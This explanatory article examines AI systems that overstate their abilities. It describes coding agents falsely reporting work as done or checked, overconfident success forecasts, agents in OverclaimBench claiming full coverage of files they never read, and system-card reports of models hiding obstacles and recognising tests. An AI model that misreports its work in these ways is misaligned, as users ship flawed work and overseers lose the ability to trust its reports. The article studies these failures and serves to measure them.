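# The hidden costs to users of AI systems that overstate their capabilities

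## False capability claims and the costs they cause

AI systems write programs, answer customers, draft legal and financial documents, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Users have to rely on statements about what these systems can do and what they have done. Some of these statements come from the companies that sell the systems and others from the systems themselves, and many go beyond the evidence. A user who believes an exaggerated claim may give the system work it cannot do, or accept work as done when it is not.

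Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves, can make false claims during routine work. In one case from a public collection of programming logs, a user asked an agent to update a pull request (a set of changes waiting for a project to accept it). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main copy of the project, while the pull request drew on a branch in a contributor's copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another upload, which also had no effect, before it traced the mistake and delivered the merge. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 agent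 reports they sampled.

### Claims, forecasts, reports and tone

A *capability claim* is any statement about what an AI system can do or has done, whether made by the seller or by the system itself. A line in a sales brochure and a system's message that a task is "Done" are both capability claims, but they reach the user at different times, and different evidence would refute them.

Sellers make their claims before users have tried the product. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced GDPval, its test of AI models on real tasks from 44 occupations, it described the models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". That figure covers only the model's running time and price, for which it is roughly right. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), the paper behind the announcement, also counts the time an expert needs to review the output and redo what fails. With that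 time included, GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, speeds the work up by a factor of 1.12 to 1.39. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) sets the two figures side by side. A buyer who takes the hundredfold figure for working hours saved would greatly overestimate the saving.

A *success forecast* is a system's own estimate, before or during a task, of the chance that it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for numerical forecasts, which can be used to measure *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated system succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Showing that a system's forecasts are too high takes a series of tasks, because a single failure after a 90% forecast may just be bad luck.

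A *work report* is the system's account, after a task, of what it did and whether that worked. The evidence already exists in logs, test results and the state of the files, so a single report can be clearly wrong. But users often read the report to avoid checking that evidence themselves.

Users also infer ability from a system's tone, even when it makes no claim about what it can do. In the experiment in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), participants rated conversational agents as 0.36 points more competent when the agents were instructed to reason in a rational style, and 0.37 points less competent when they were instructed to sound pessimistic. Style alone produced this effect, though it was small, explaining about 6% of the variation in the ratings. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) used texts about artificial sweeteners that had passed through a long chain of AI retellings. Hedged wording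 became more assertive, and readers found the retold versions more credible by 0.5 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, even though retelling adds no evidence. Readers' intentions to act on the text did not rise correspondingly, so a confident tone may do less damage than the ratings suggest.

### Overclaims and honest failures

An *overclaim* is a capability claim that goes beyond what the evidence available to the claimant supports, whether or not the claim is true. If an agent runs every test it has and accurately reports that they all passed, it has not overclaimed, even if the tests missed a bug. It has overclaimed if it reports testing a program it never ran, even if the program works well.

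Another case that Yang and colleagues describe contains both a plain error and an overclaim. A user complained of missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and declared that this "ensures tables exist". The routine discarded every block of commands that began with a comment, and every block did. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The faulty routine is a plain error of the kind human programmers make daily. The agent overclaimed when it wrote "ensures", because its records contained the code change but no evidence that the change worked.

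Another agent tested a plugin by itself, with a stand-in for OpenCode, the program it belonged to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would now start normally. It hung on the user's next try. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." That one sentence would have made the report honest, though the plugin would still have hung.

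The costs of a false capability claim are best measured by comparing the overclaiming system with one that fails just as often but tells users so. Comparing it with a system that never fails exaggerates those costs, because it attributes the whole cost of each failure to the claim. Failures have some cost to users even when the system is open about them, so only the additional cost is due to the false claim.

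*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) makes this distinction in tests where AI agents handle simulated customers. The company's database shows whether the agent did the job, and the agent's last message shows what it led the customer to believe. In a "false success", the agent might tell the customer that it has refunded $686 to their card when the database holds no such refund. In an "honest failure", the customer also goes without the refund but knows it, because the agent admits that it cannot do what they want or passes the conversation to a person.

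### What the user loses

The most obvious loss is time. The user tries something that can't work, or builds on work that doesn't exist, and then has to find out what went wrong. In the logs Yang and colleagues studied, dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity.

If nobody notices in time, the result is a *flawed deliverable*, meaning finished work, such as a report, filing or program, that contains errors when someone hands it on or uses it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example that is hard to blame on a careless user. The developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that everything was complete and working. The agent answered that it had done a full review and that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address, one of the things the feature was for,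 and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column.

A false claim also delays *escalation*, which means passing a problem from the AI system to a qualified person. An agent that admits it can't solve a problem often ends by transferring the customer to a person. If it falsely says that a refund is on its way, the customer has little reason to ask for a human agent.

The last loss comes after the user has stopped believing the system. The user then has to check good work as well as bad. This *checking cost*, the time and money spent finding out whether the system's work is right, can be large even when the work is sound. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) recounts how researchers used language models to settle a question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. The result was correct, but reviewing the argument took longer than producing it with the models,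 mainly because the models' presentation had gaps and ambiguities. The researchers could not skip the review, because asking the models to criticise their own solution had reduced the false claims of correctness but not eliminated them.

### A simple cost model

How much an overclaim costs depends on what the user would have done without it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost of trying the AI once, having an expert review the output, and letting the expert do the job if the output is not good enough. On their tasks, the expert's own work cost $361 on average and the review cost $86, while the model's fee was tiny. The routine therefore costs the same as having the expert do the job alone when the AI's output is good enough about 24% of the time. It cost more than the expert alone with GPT-4o, a 2024 model whose work beat the expert's in 12.5% of comparisons, but less with GPT-5,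 whose work did so in 39%.

Their routine assumes that the review catches every failure and, as they note, leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. False claims do much of their damage through undetected failures and catastrophic mistakes, so the model here allows for both.

An expert would do the job for *E*. Trying the AI first costs *a*, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the user notices with probability *d*, and then pays the expert after all, plus *D* for the delay. With probability 1 − *d* the user does not notice, and the flawed work causes harm *H*. The average cost of a failure is therefore

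*K* = *d*(*E* + *D*) + (1 − *d*)*H*

and the average cost of trying the AI first is

*a* + (1 − *p*)*K*.

The user does better with the AI when this comes to less than *E*. Solving for *p* gives the lowest success rate at which the AI is worth trying:

*p*\* = 1 − (*E* − *a*)/*K*.

If *K* is smaller than *E* − *a*, this threshold is below zero and a try always pays.

Suppose *E* is $400, *a* is $40, *D* is $100 and *H* is $2,000, and the user notices 80% of failures, so *d* is 0.8. These figures are invented, though *E* is close to the $398 that Patwardhan and colleagues give as the mean value of a task. Then *K* is 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $800, and *p*\* is 1 − 360/800 = 0.55, so a system that succeeds less than 55% of the time is not worth trying.

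| True *p* | What the user hears | *d* | User's choice | Average cost | Loss against the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | expert | $400 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | AI | $520 | $120 |
| 0.4 | 0.9, then a false "done and checked" | 0.5 | AI | $790 | $390 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | AI | $280 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | expert | $400 | $280 |
| 0.4 | 0.4, and every failure announced | 1 | AI | $340 | none |

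A user who knows that the system succeeds 40% of the time goes to the expert. A user who is told it succeeds 90% of the time tries the AI and pays $40 + 0.6 × $800 = $520 on average, which is $120 more than going to the expert. If the system also reports "done and checked" when it has checked nothing, and the user therefore notices only half of the failures, *K* rises from $800 to $1,250 and the average cost to $790. That is $390 more than the expert would cost, and most of the difference comes from the false work report rather than the forecast.

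An exaggerated forecast costs the user money when it moves them across the threshold. If the true *p* is 0.7, the user should try the AI anyway, so hearing 0.9 changes nothing as long as *d* stays the same. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds the same abrupt switch in a more general model, where workers choose how much to delegate and how hard to check. Small differences in ability or belief tip a worker from doing the job by hand to delegating all of it. In the paper's simulation, the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and believing the rate is 70% is enough to widen the range of workers whose output gets worse once they have AI.

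AI systems that overestimate their abilities can also make bad decisions when they choose their own tasks. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, so a risk-neutral model should accept a contract only if its chance of success is above 50%. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, but they still chose badly because those forecasts were too high.

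Understatement can also harm users. A user who is told that a system has a 0.5 chance of success, when it actually succeeds nine times in ten, goes to the expert and pays $400 for a job that would have cost $120. In this example, understatement does more harm than the exaggerated forecast did, which is a reason for AI systems not to hedge everything. In Lijo's model of checking, overstating reliability tenfold causes almost five times as much loss as understating it tenfold, provided that errors are common enough to be worth looking for. This seems to point the other way, but the worker in that model has already accepted the AI's draft and decides only how long to check it. Too much doubt then adds some minutes of reading, whereas the loss is much larger when doubt keeps the user from using a good system at all.

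The bottom row of the table, the honest-failure comparison, shows a system that still fails six times in ten but reports each failure, so *d* is 1 and *K* falls to $500. Trying it first costs $340 on average, less than the expert, and the threshold drops from 0.55 to 0.28. Honest work reports can therefore make a poor system worth using when unreliable ones would not. By this measure, the false claims account for $450 of the $790.

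All this depends on how far a false claim lowers *d*, and the best evidence here comes from AI reviewers, not people. Lijo had one of Anthropic's Claude models check short financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up any of them in the companies' filings. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer's instructions stated this rate, it always checked and let no error through. When they stated a false rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. In the cost model, this means *d* fell from 1 to 0.25, a steeper drop than in the invented example above. Adding a warning to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. The instructions also stated the cost of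 a lookup and of a missed error, so the reviewer was partly working from a calculation it had been given. People may be lazier or more suspicious.

Still, the experiment undermines the row in the table where exaggerating the success rate from 0.7 to 0.9 cost the user nothing, because that row assumes *d* stays the same. A user who believes the AI succeeds 90% of the time has less reason to check its work, and if *d* falls to 0.5, the average cost rises from $280 to $415, slightly more than the expert costs. An exaggerated forecast can therefore harm even a user who would have tried the AI anyway, by changing how closely they check the result.

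Lost trust has the opposite effect, leading users to check results unnecessarily or give up useful tools. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a thorough check costs $80 and catches everything. If a system succeeds 90% of the time and reports its failures, a user who can believe those reports pays $90 on average, while one who can't checks every result and pays $170. For the system that succeeds 40% of the time, checking everything raises the cost to $420, so the user gives up a tool that would have saved $60 a job if its reports had been reliable.

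*H* is the quantity in the model that users are least likely to know, and it changes the threshold a lot. If an unnoticed failure does $500 of harm, the same as a noticed one, *p*\* is 0.28. If it does $10,000 of harm, *p*\* is 0.85. Expert graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures in GDPval to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if anyone used them, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not estimate the cost of those failures. The model also leaves out expert mistakes, which makes the AI look worse than it should.

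The person who decides whether to use an AI system does not always bear the harm. Suppose a client bears all of *H*. The user's own average cost of a failure is then only $400, and the user's private threshold is 0.10. Trying the 40% system first is worthwhile for the user at $280, even though the total cost to user and client is still $520. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. It can happen without anyone misleading the user, so some flawed work would go out even if every forecast and report were true.

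## Tests of what AI systems say about their own abilities and work

In the cost model, a user's loss depends on how far a system's forecasts exceed its real success rate and on how often its reports omit a failure. Researchers have measured both, mostly on programming and other computer tasks, where they can check what happened with a test suite or a log.

### Forecasts

Barkan and colleagues first tested models on 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model to estimate its chance of success on each task before writing any code, and separately had it do the task. Every model overestimated its success rate. Newer and larger models were mostly no better at estimating it than older ones, although among the Claude models overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose.

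Users can learn to correct for forecasts that are consistently too high. If a system forecasts an 80% chance of success but succeeds half the time, they can read its 80% as 50%. This correction doesn't help them decide which tasks to hand over if the system gives the same forecast for tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail. The usual measure of how well forecasts separate the two is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Most of the models scored above 0.5, so their forecasts were somewhat informative.

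The contract experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model could accept or refuse nine contracts, offered one after another, and earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting or refusing every offer would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted, and the whole history stayed in its prompt.

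GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or choices over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth offer and made money. But its forecasts fell much less than its acceptances, so it had mostly become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. No model's average forecast fell as low as 50%, even when the model was given a record of failing half the time. The forecasts would still mislead a user, even where the system's choices had improved.

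The third experiment used 499 real issues from open-source projects, which take an agent many steps to fix. After every step, the model gave a new estimate of its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but they also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. By the late steps, the estimates were worse than at the start at separating the tasks the models would solve from those they would fail. They therefore help least late in a run, when a user deciding whether to stop the agent would find them most useful. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. The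 newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old, and the first two experiments switched off hidden reasoning, so the exact numbers may well have changed.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one copy of the model attempt 100 tasks from a harder benchmark, where a solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. A second copy, which could read the finished code but not run the tests, estimated the chance that each solution was right.

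| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Sorting score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

These estimates come after the work, so they are closer to work reports than to forecasts. A user would want such estimates when deciding which results to check by hand, but these would be a poor guide. Gemini's estimates clustered near 100% whether or not the code worked.

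Seeing the finished code may even have made the models' estimates worse. Their estimates before any attempt sorted the tasks slightly better (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), though with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success in advance and named the main risk, a setting in the Chromium browser whose exact name it could not look up. After reading a plausible-looking solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

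Estimates made partway through the work fell as it went on, whereas Barkan and colleagues found that the Sonnet models' estimates rose. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much on tasks that ended well as on tasks that ended badly. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent while Kaddour and colleagues asked an onlooker, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the trend.

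Changing the instructions helped more. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to look for bugs instead of judging whether the code was correct, the share of failed solutions that it rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad code, which a user could have done for free by subtracting a fixed amount. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad code, but the difference was not statistically significant. The more thorough review cost 52 cents a task instead of 23. Asking other companies' models for second opinions looks less promising. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether the attempt would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

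Some evidence suggests that stronger models overestimate themselves less. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, two models small enough to run on a consumer device, with GLM-5.2, a far more capable model whose weights anyone can download. The models had to do jobs such as configuring servers by typing commands, and they forecast their chances of success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2's average forecast exceeded its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B's by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B's by 38. On the harder benchmark, all three lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates dropped, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

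The three models succeeded in about 73%, 55% and 42% of single attempts on the easier benchmark, so their average forecasts must have been near 86%, 77% and 80%. Someone choosing between them by their forecasts would see little difference and would rank the weakest model second. In the cost model's worked example, trying the AI is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 55% of the time. Relying on GLM-5.2's forecasts still leads to the right choice there, but relying on Qwen3.5-9B's means giving it jobs that should have gone to an expert. On the task token-auth-websocket, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The comparison includes only one large model, though, and Barkan and colleagues found no such trend among the GPT and Llama models.

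### Work reports

After a task, the agent no longer has to predict anything, because its log records what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test that compares agents' reports with their logs. In earlier tests, researchers had mostly broken a tool or withheld a file and watched whether the agent admitted it. The tasks in OverclaimBench are long but feasible, and nothing is broken.

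The agent gets a folder of files and one of five review jobs: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, or deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. All the files together fit into the model's working memory, so an agent that skips some of them has not run out of room. The prompt includes a request to explain what the review covered, and no pressure to conceal anything. The commercial models ran in their makers' own programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, as they would for a customer.

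A script then checks the log and counts a file as *touched* if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file. This standard is very lenient, since an agent can touch a thousand-line file by seeing one of its lines. If any file remains untouched, another AI model compares the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched and untouched files and assigns one of three labels. The label is *admission* if the agent discloses that its review was incomplete, *omission* if it leaves out the gap without claiming full coverage, and *overclaim*, in a narrower sense than the general one, if it falsely states that it read everything.

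Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each set of files and recorded beforehand every line a reader needs to spot each one. They could then identify the defects a user would miss because files went unread.

Twelve models did a total of 1,140 reviews. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file untouched, and 80.4% of these incomplete reviews misled the user, either by falsely claiming full coverage or by not mentioning the gap. Every model misled the user in at least 59% of its incomplete reviews. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete reviews and almost never just left the gap out, while Grok-4.6 made the false claim in 10% and didn't mention the gap in 66%.

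If none of the complete reviews wrongly reported a gap, users would have seen no mention of one in 988 of the 1,140 reviews, and 622 of those 988 (63%) were incomplete.

| Review | Number of reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (all files touched) | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, admission | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, omission | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, overclaim | 409 | 58.2% |

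Overclaiming reviews missed defects about 1.8 times as often as complete ones because the agents had not read the relevant lines, not because they made a false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. Using the difference between the two kinds of review to measure the effect of the false claim repeats the mistake of comparing a dishonest failure with a success.

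The better comparison is with the reviews that admitted to incomplete work, and these missed the most defects of all. Honesty did not go along with better work here, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the planted errors were hard to find. But even if both groups had missed equally many defects, the admissions would have left users better informed. A user who reads that the agent skipped a third of the files knows to send it back or have an expert check those files, while a user who reads that it checked everything ships the payments service. In the cost model, an admission does not change the success rate *p*, and its value comes entirely from raising *d*, the chance that the user notices the failure.

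In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the agent to divide the work among subagents, copies that each take a part of the job. Requiring it raised the share of complete reviews. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled the user rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. More capable models within each family were no more honest about the gaps in their reviews.

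These rates come from tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding. They used large collections of files in nested folders and spread the evidence for a defect over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models, and there were only five jobs. The 67.9% therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents skip files in ordinary use. The 80.4% seems a more reliable measure of honesty, because it covers only what agents wrote after skipping something, but it also varied a good deal from job to job.

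Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found a lower rate of false reports when they had coding agents build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. They compared the agents' final reports with the logs, the delivered code and the test feedback. The records contradicted the claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and in 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing one, or roughly 15% overall. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of reports in logs of real sessions. *AgentSWE* used a stricter test, counting only claims that the records contradicted and not those that merely lacked support.

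In all nine of the contradicted reports, the agent claimed to have completed the task. No report of partial failure turned out to be wrong. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that users can trust an agent's reports of partial failure and focus their checking on its claims of completion.

The agents built under these commissions also made false reports. In 13 of 33 deliveries that added features to an existing product, the product reported outcomes that its own records contradicted. One product, which was supposed to document the effects of code changes, left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every test but still reported that its run was complete.

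A truthful report can also mislead. Each builder of a new agent could test its work on two sample cases, and in eleven runs the last score on these was at least 90 out of 100. Those eleven agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, which covered the rest of the written brief. A builder that reports such a score does not overclaim if it mentions that the score comes from two cases, but many customers will still take it as a rating of the whole product.

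### Why training may produce false claims

After a model's initial training, developers shape its behaviour by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a human or automatic grader rates highly. If the grader sees only the final message, a convincing false report can receive as much reward as finished work. It can also receive more than an honest report of partial work, in which case training discourages disclosure. The problem stays hidden on easy tasks, where doing the work takes little effort. Longer tasks take more work, but a false claim of completion still takes only a few words. Smyth and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. It is consistent with OpenAI's own account, which attributes its o3 model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

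Their other explanation is that the training tasks may have been so manageable that the model always did what it reported, in which case the grader need not have been fooled. Rewarding the model for finishing and rewarding it for claiming to have finished would then have favored exactly the same attempts, so training would not have taught it which of the two mattered. The difference would show only later, on a task long enough to lead the model to skip some of the work.

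The two explanations call for different fixes. If graders are being fooled, they need to see the log. If the training tasks were too easy, developers need to add tasks on which honest and dishonest reports would differ. After o3, OpenAI tried something like the second fix by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Nobody has run the same test on versions without the training, so it may still have helped. But it did not reliably get the models to disclose that they had left a feasible task unfinished.

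Scoring can also encourage models to overstate what they know in plain question answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, pointed out that common tests give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a wrong guess loses no points. For example, a model might be sure of 60 answers on a 100-question test and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It would average 64 points if it guessed on those 40, compared with 60 if it answered "I don't know". A developer who selects models by this score will therefore choose one that guesses.

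Subtracting a point for each wrong answer reverses the order. The guessing model now gets 60 + 4 − 36 = 28 points and the honest one still gets 60. In general, if a wrong answer costs *c* points, a guess with chance *p* of being right is worth

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 1 makes it pay to abstain below 50%, a penalty of 3 below 75%, and a penalty of 9 below 90%. To make a model abstain below some threshold *t*, the test should charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The user in the cost model's example, who wants the system to try only when its chance is above 55%, needs a penalty of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2.

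A penalty improves a model's choices only if the model's forecasts are reasonably accurate. The contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered used this same scoring rule with a penalty of 1, and the overconfident models accepted too many. If a model forecasts a 70% chance of success when the real chance is 40%, its forecast implies a gain of 0.4 points per attempt, but it loses 0.2 on average. Using this scoring rule in training as well as testing should reduce the overconfidence.

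Work reports are harder to score than quiz answers because no answer key lists what the agent did, so somebody has to read the log. Suppose an agent has done half of a job. An honest report earns half a point. A false claim of completion earns a full point if the grader doesn't check the log and loses *c* points if the grader does. If the grader checks one log in ten, the false claim earns 0.9 − 0.1*c* points on average, so the honest report scores higher only if *c* is above 4. If the grader checks half the logs, any penalty is enough. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer who wants honest reports may do better by inspecting more logs than by raising the penalty.

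### The makers' own results

OpenAI and Anthropic now test for false reports and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents on capabilities and risks that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a chapter on deceptive interactions with users, with one test on coding and another on a broken search tool. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But the flags cover every kind of misbehaviour, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from more honest reports.

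The next release was worse on this point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OverclaimBench would class these failures as omissions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses them under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, but customers who use the models through other software may not get those instructions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that even the unchanged scores are good news. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being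 tested.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than the earlier Sonnet 4.6 on at least one of the company's evaluations, in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that went through the system card for Claude Fable 5, 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

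Other findings from Anthropic are less favorable. The same card covers Mythos 5, and *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarizes the card's account of 886 sessions of internal use, reports that the model skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. According to the Opus 5 card, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic wrote that the later Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

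Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time in Anthropic's summary test, but in OverclaimBench it misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The most likely reason for the difference is that the log in Anthropic's test contains failing tests, which the model only has to mention. To report an incomplete review in OverclaimBench, the agent has to compare the files it opened with the files it was supposed to open, without an error message to prompt it. If so, a good score on a test like Anthropic's gives users little assurance that an agent will tell them when it has stopped partway through a task.

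## Experiments on what users expect of AI and what they get

A capability claim can cost a user money only by changing what the user believes, so evidence on users' beliefs matters as much as evidence on the systems. Many experiments compare what users expected from AI with what they got, which shows that users are mistaken but not who misled them. To trace a loss to a false claim, an experimenter has to keep the AI system the same and change only what users hear about it. Fewer studies do this, and most of them use artificial tasks.

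### Programmers who expected to save time

The best-known measurement of the gap between what users expect of AI and what they get is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, using the AI tools of February to June 2025.

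The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, although they stood to earn money for accurate predictions. The 34 economists expected a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning researchers expected 38%.

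The programmers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they expected AI to speed them up, and it slowed them down. They could have avoided the slowdown, since the rules let them work without AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI among five likely causes of the slowdown. The others include the AI's unreliability (the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and the programmers' deep knowledge of their code, which left the AI little to add.

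Under the cost model, the programmers tried the AI on tasks where it was not worth trying. But nobody in the trial told them it would save 24%. They may have got that idea from advertising or colleagues, or because working with AI felt easier, as some reported.

The slowdown was measured with models that are now more than a year and a half old, in a setting that favoured unaided experts, so it may not apply to current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In an update the following February, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task times by −18% for the returning programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). These estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero.

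METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

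With the trial in trouble, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave medians of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected the figure for value to be lower than the figure for speed, because people use AI for extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as building a nonessential dashboard.

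These self-reported gains are hard to trust. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's employees, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, though they may have been overcorrecting. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

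The programmers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. The survey respondents reported a threefold speedup, which means 67% less time. If they were wrong by as much, the actual saving would be about 27%. There is no particular reason to think the error has stayed the same size, but the calculation shows that users can greatly overestimate a benefit and still be right to use the AI.

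### Tasks too small to be worth a prompt

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar error among ordinary Americans doing very small tasks. Their three studies had 2,691 participants, a total that counts twice the 307 people who took part in both halves of the second study. The easy tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming one Olympic medallist and finding another word for "enjoy". Even the harder versions took less than five minutes.

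In the second study, one sample predicted how long the tasks would take and another did them, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot. The forecasters expected AI to cut the average time from 99 seconds to 43.3, a saving of 55.7 seconds. The actual averages were 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 with AI, a saving of 7.5 seconds that was not statistically significant. The forecast for working alone was nearly right, but working with AI took about twice as long as predicted. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and reading and using the reply took the rest.

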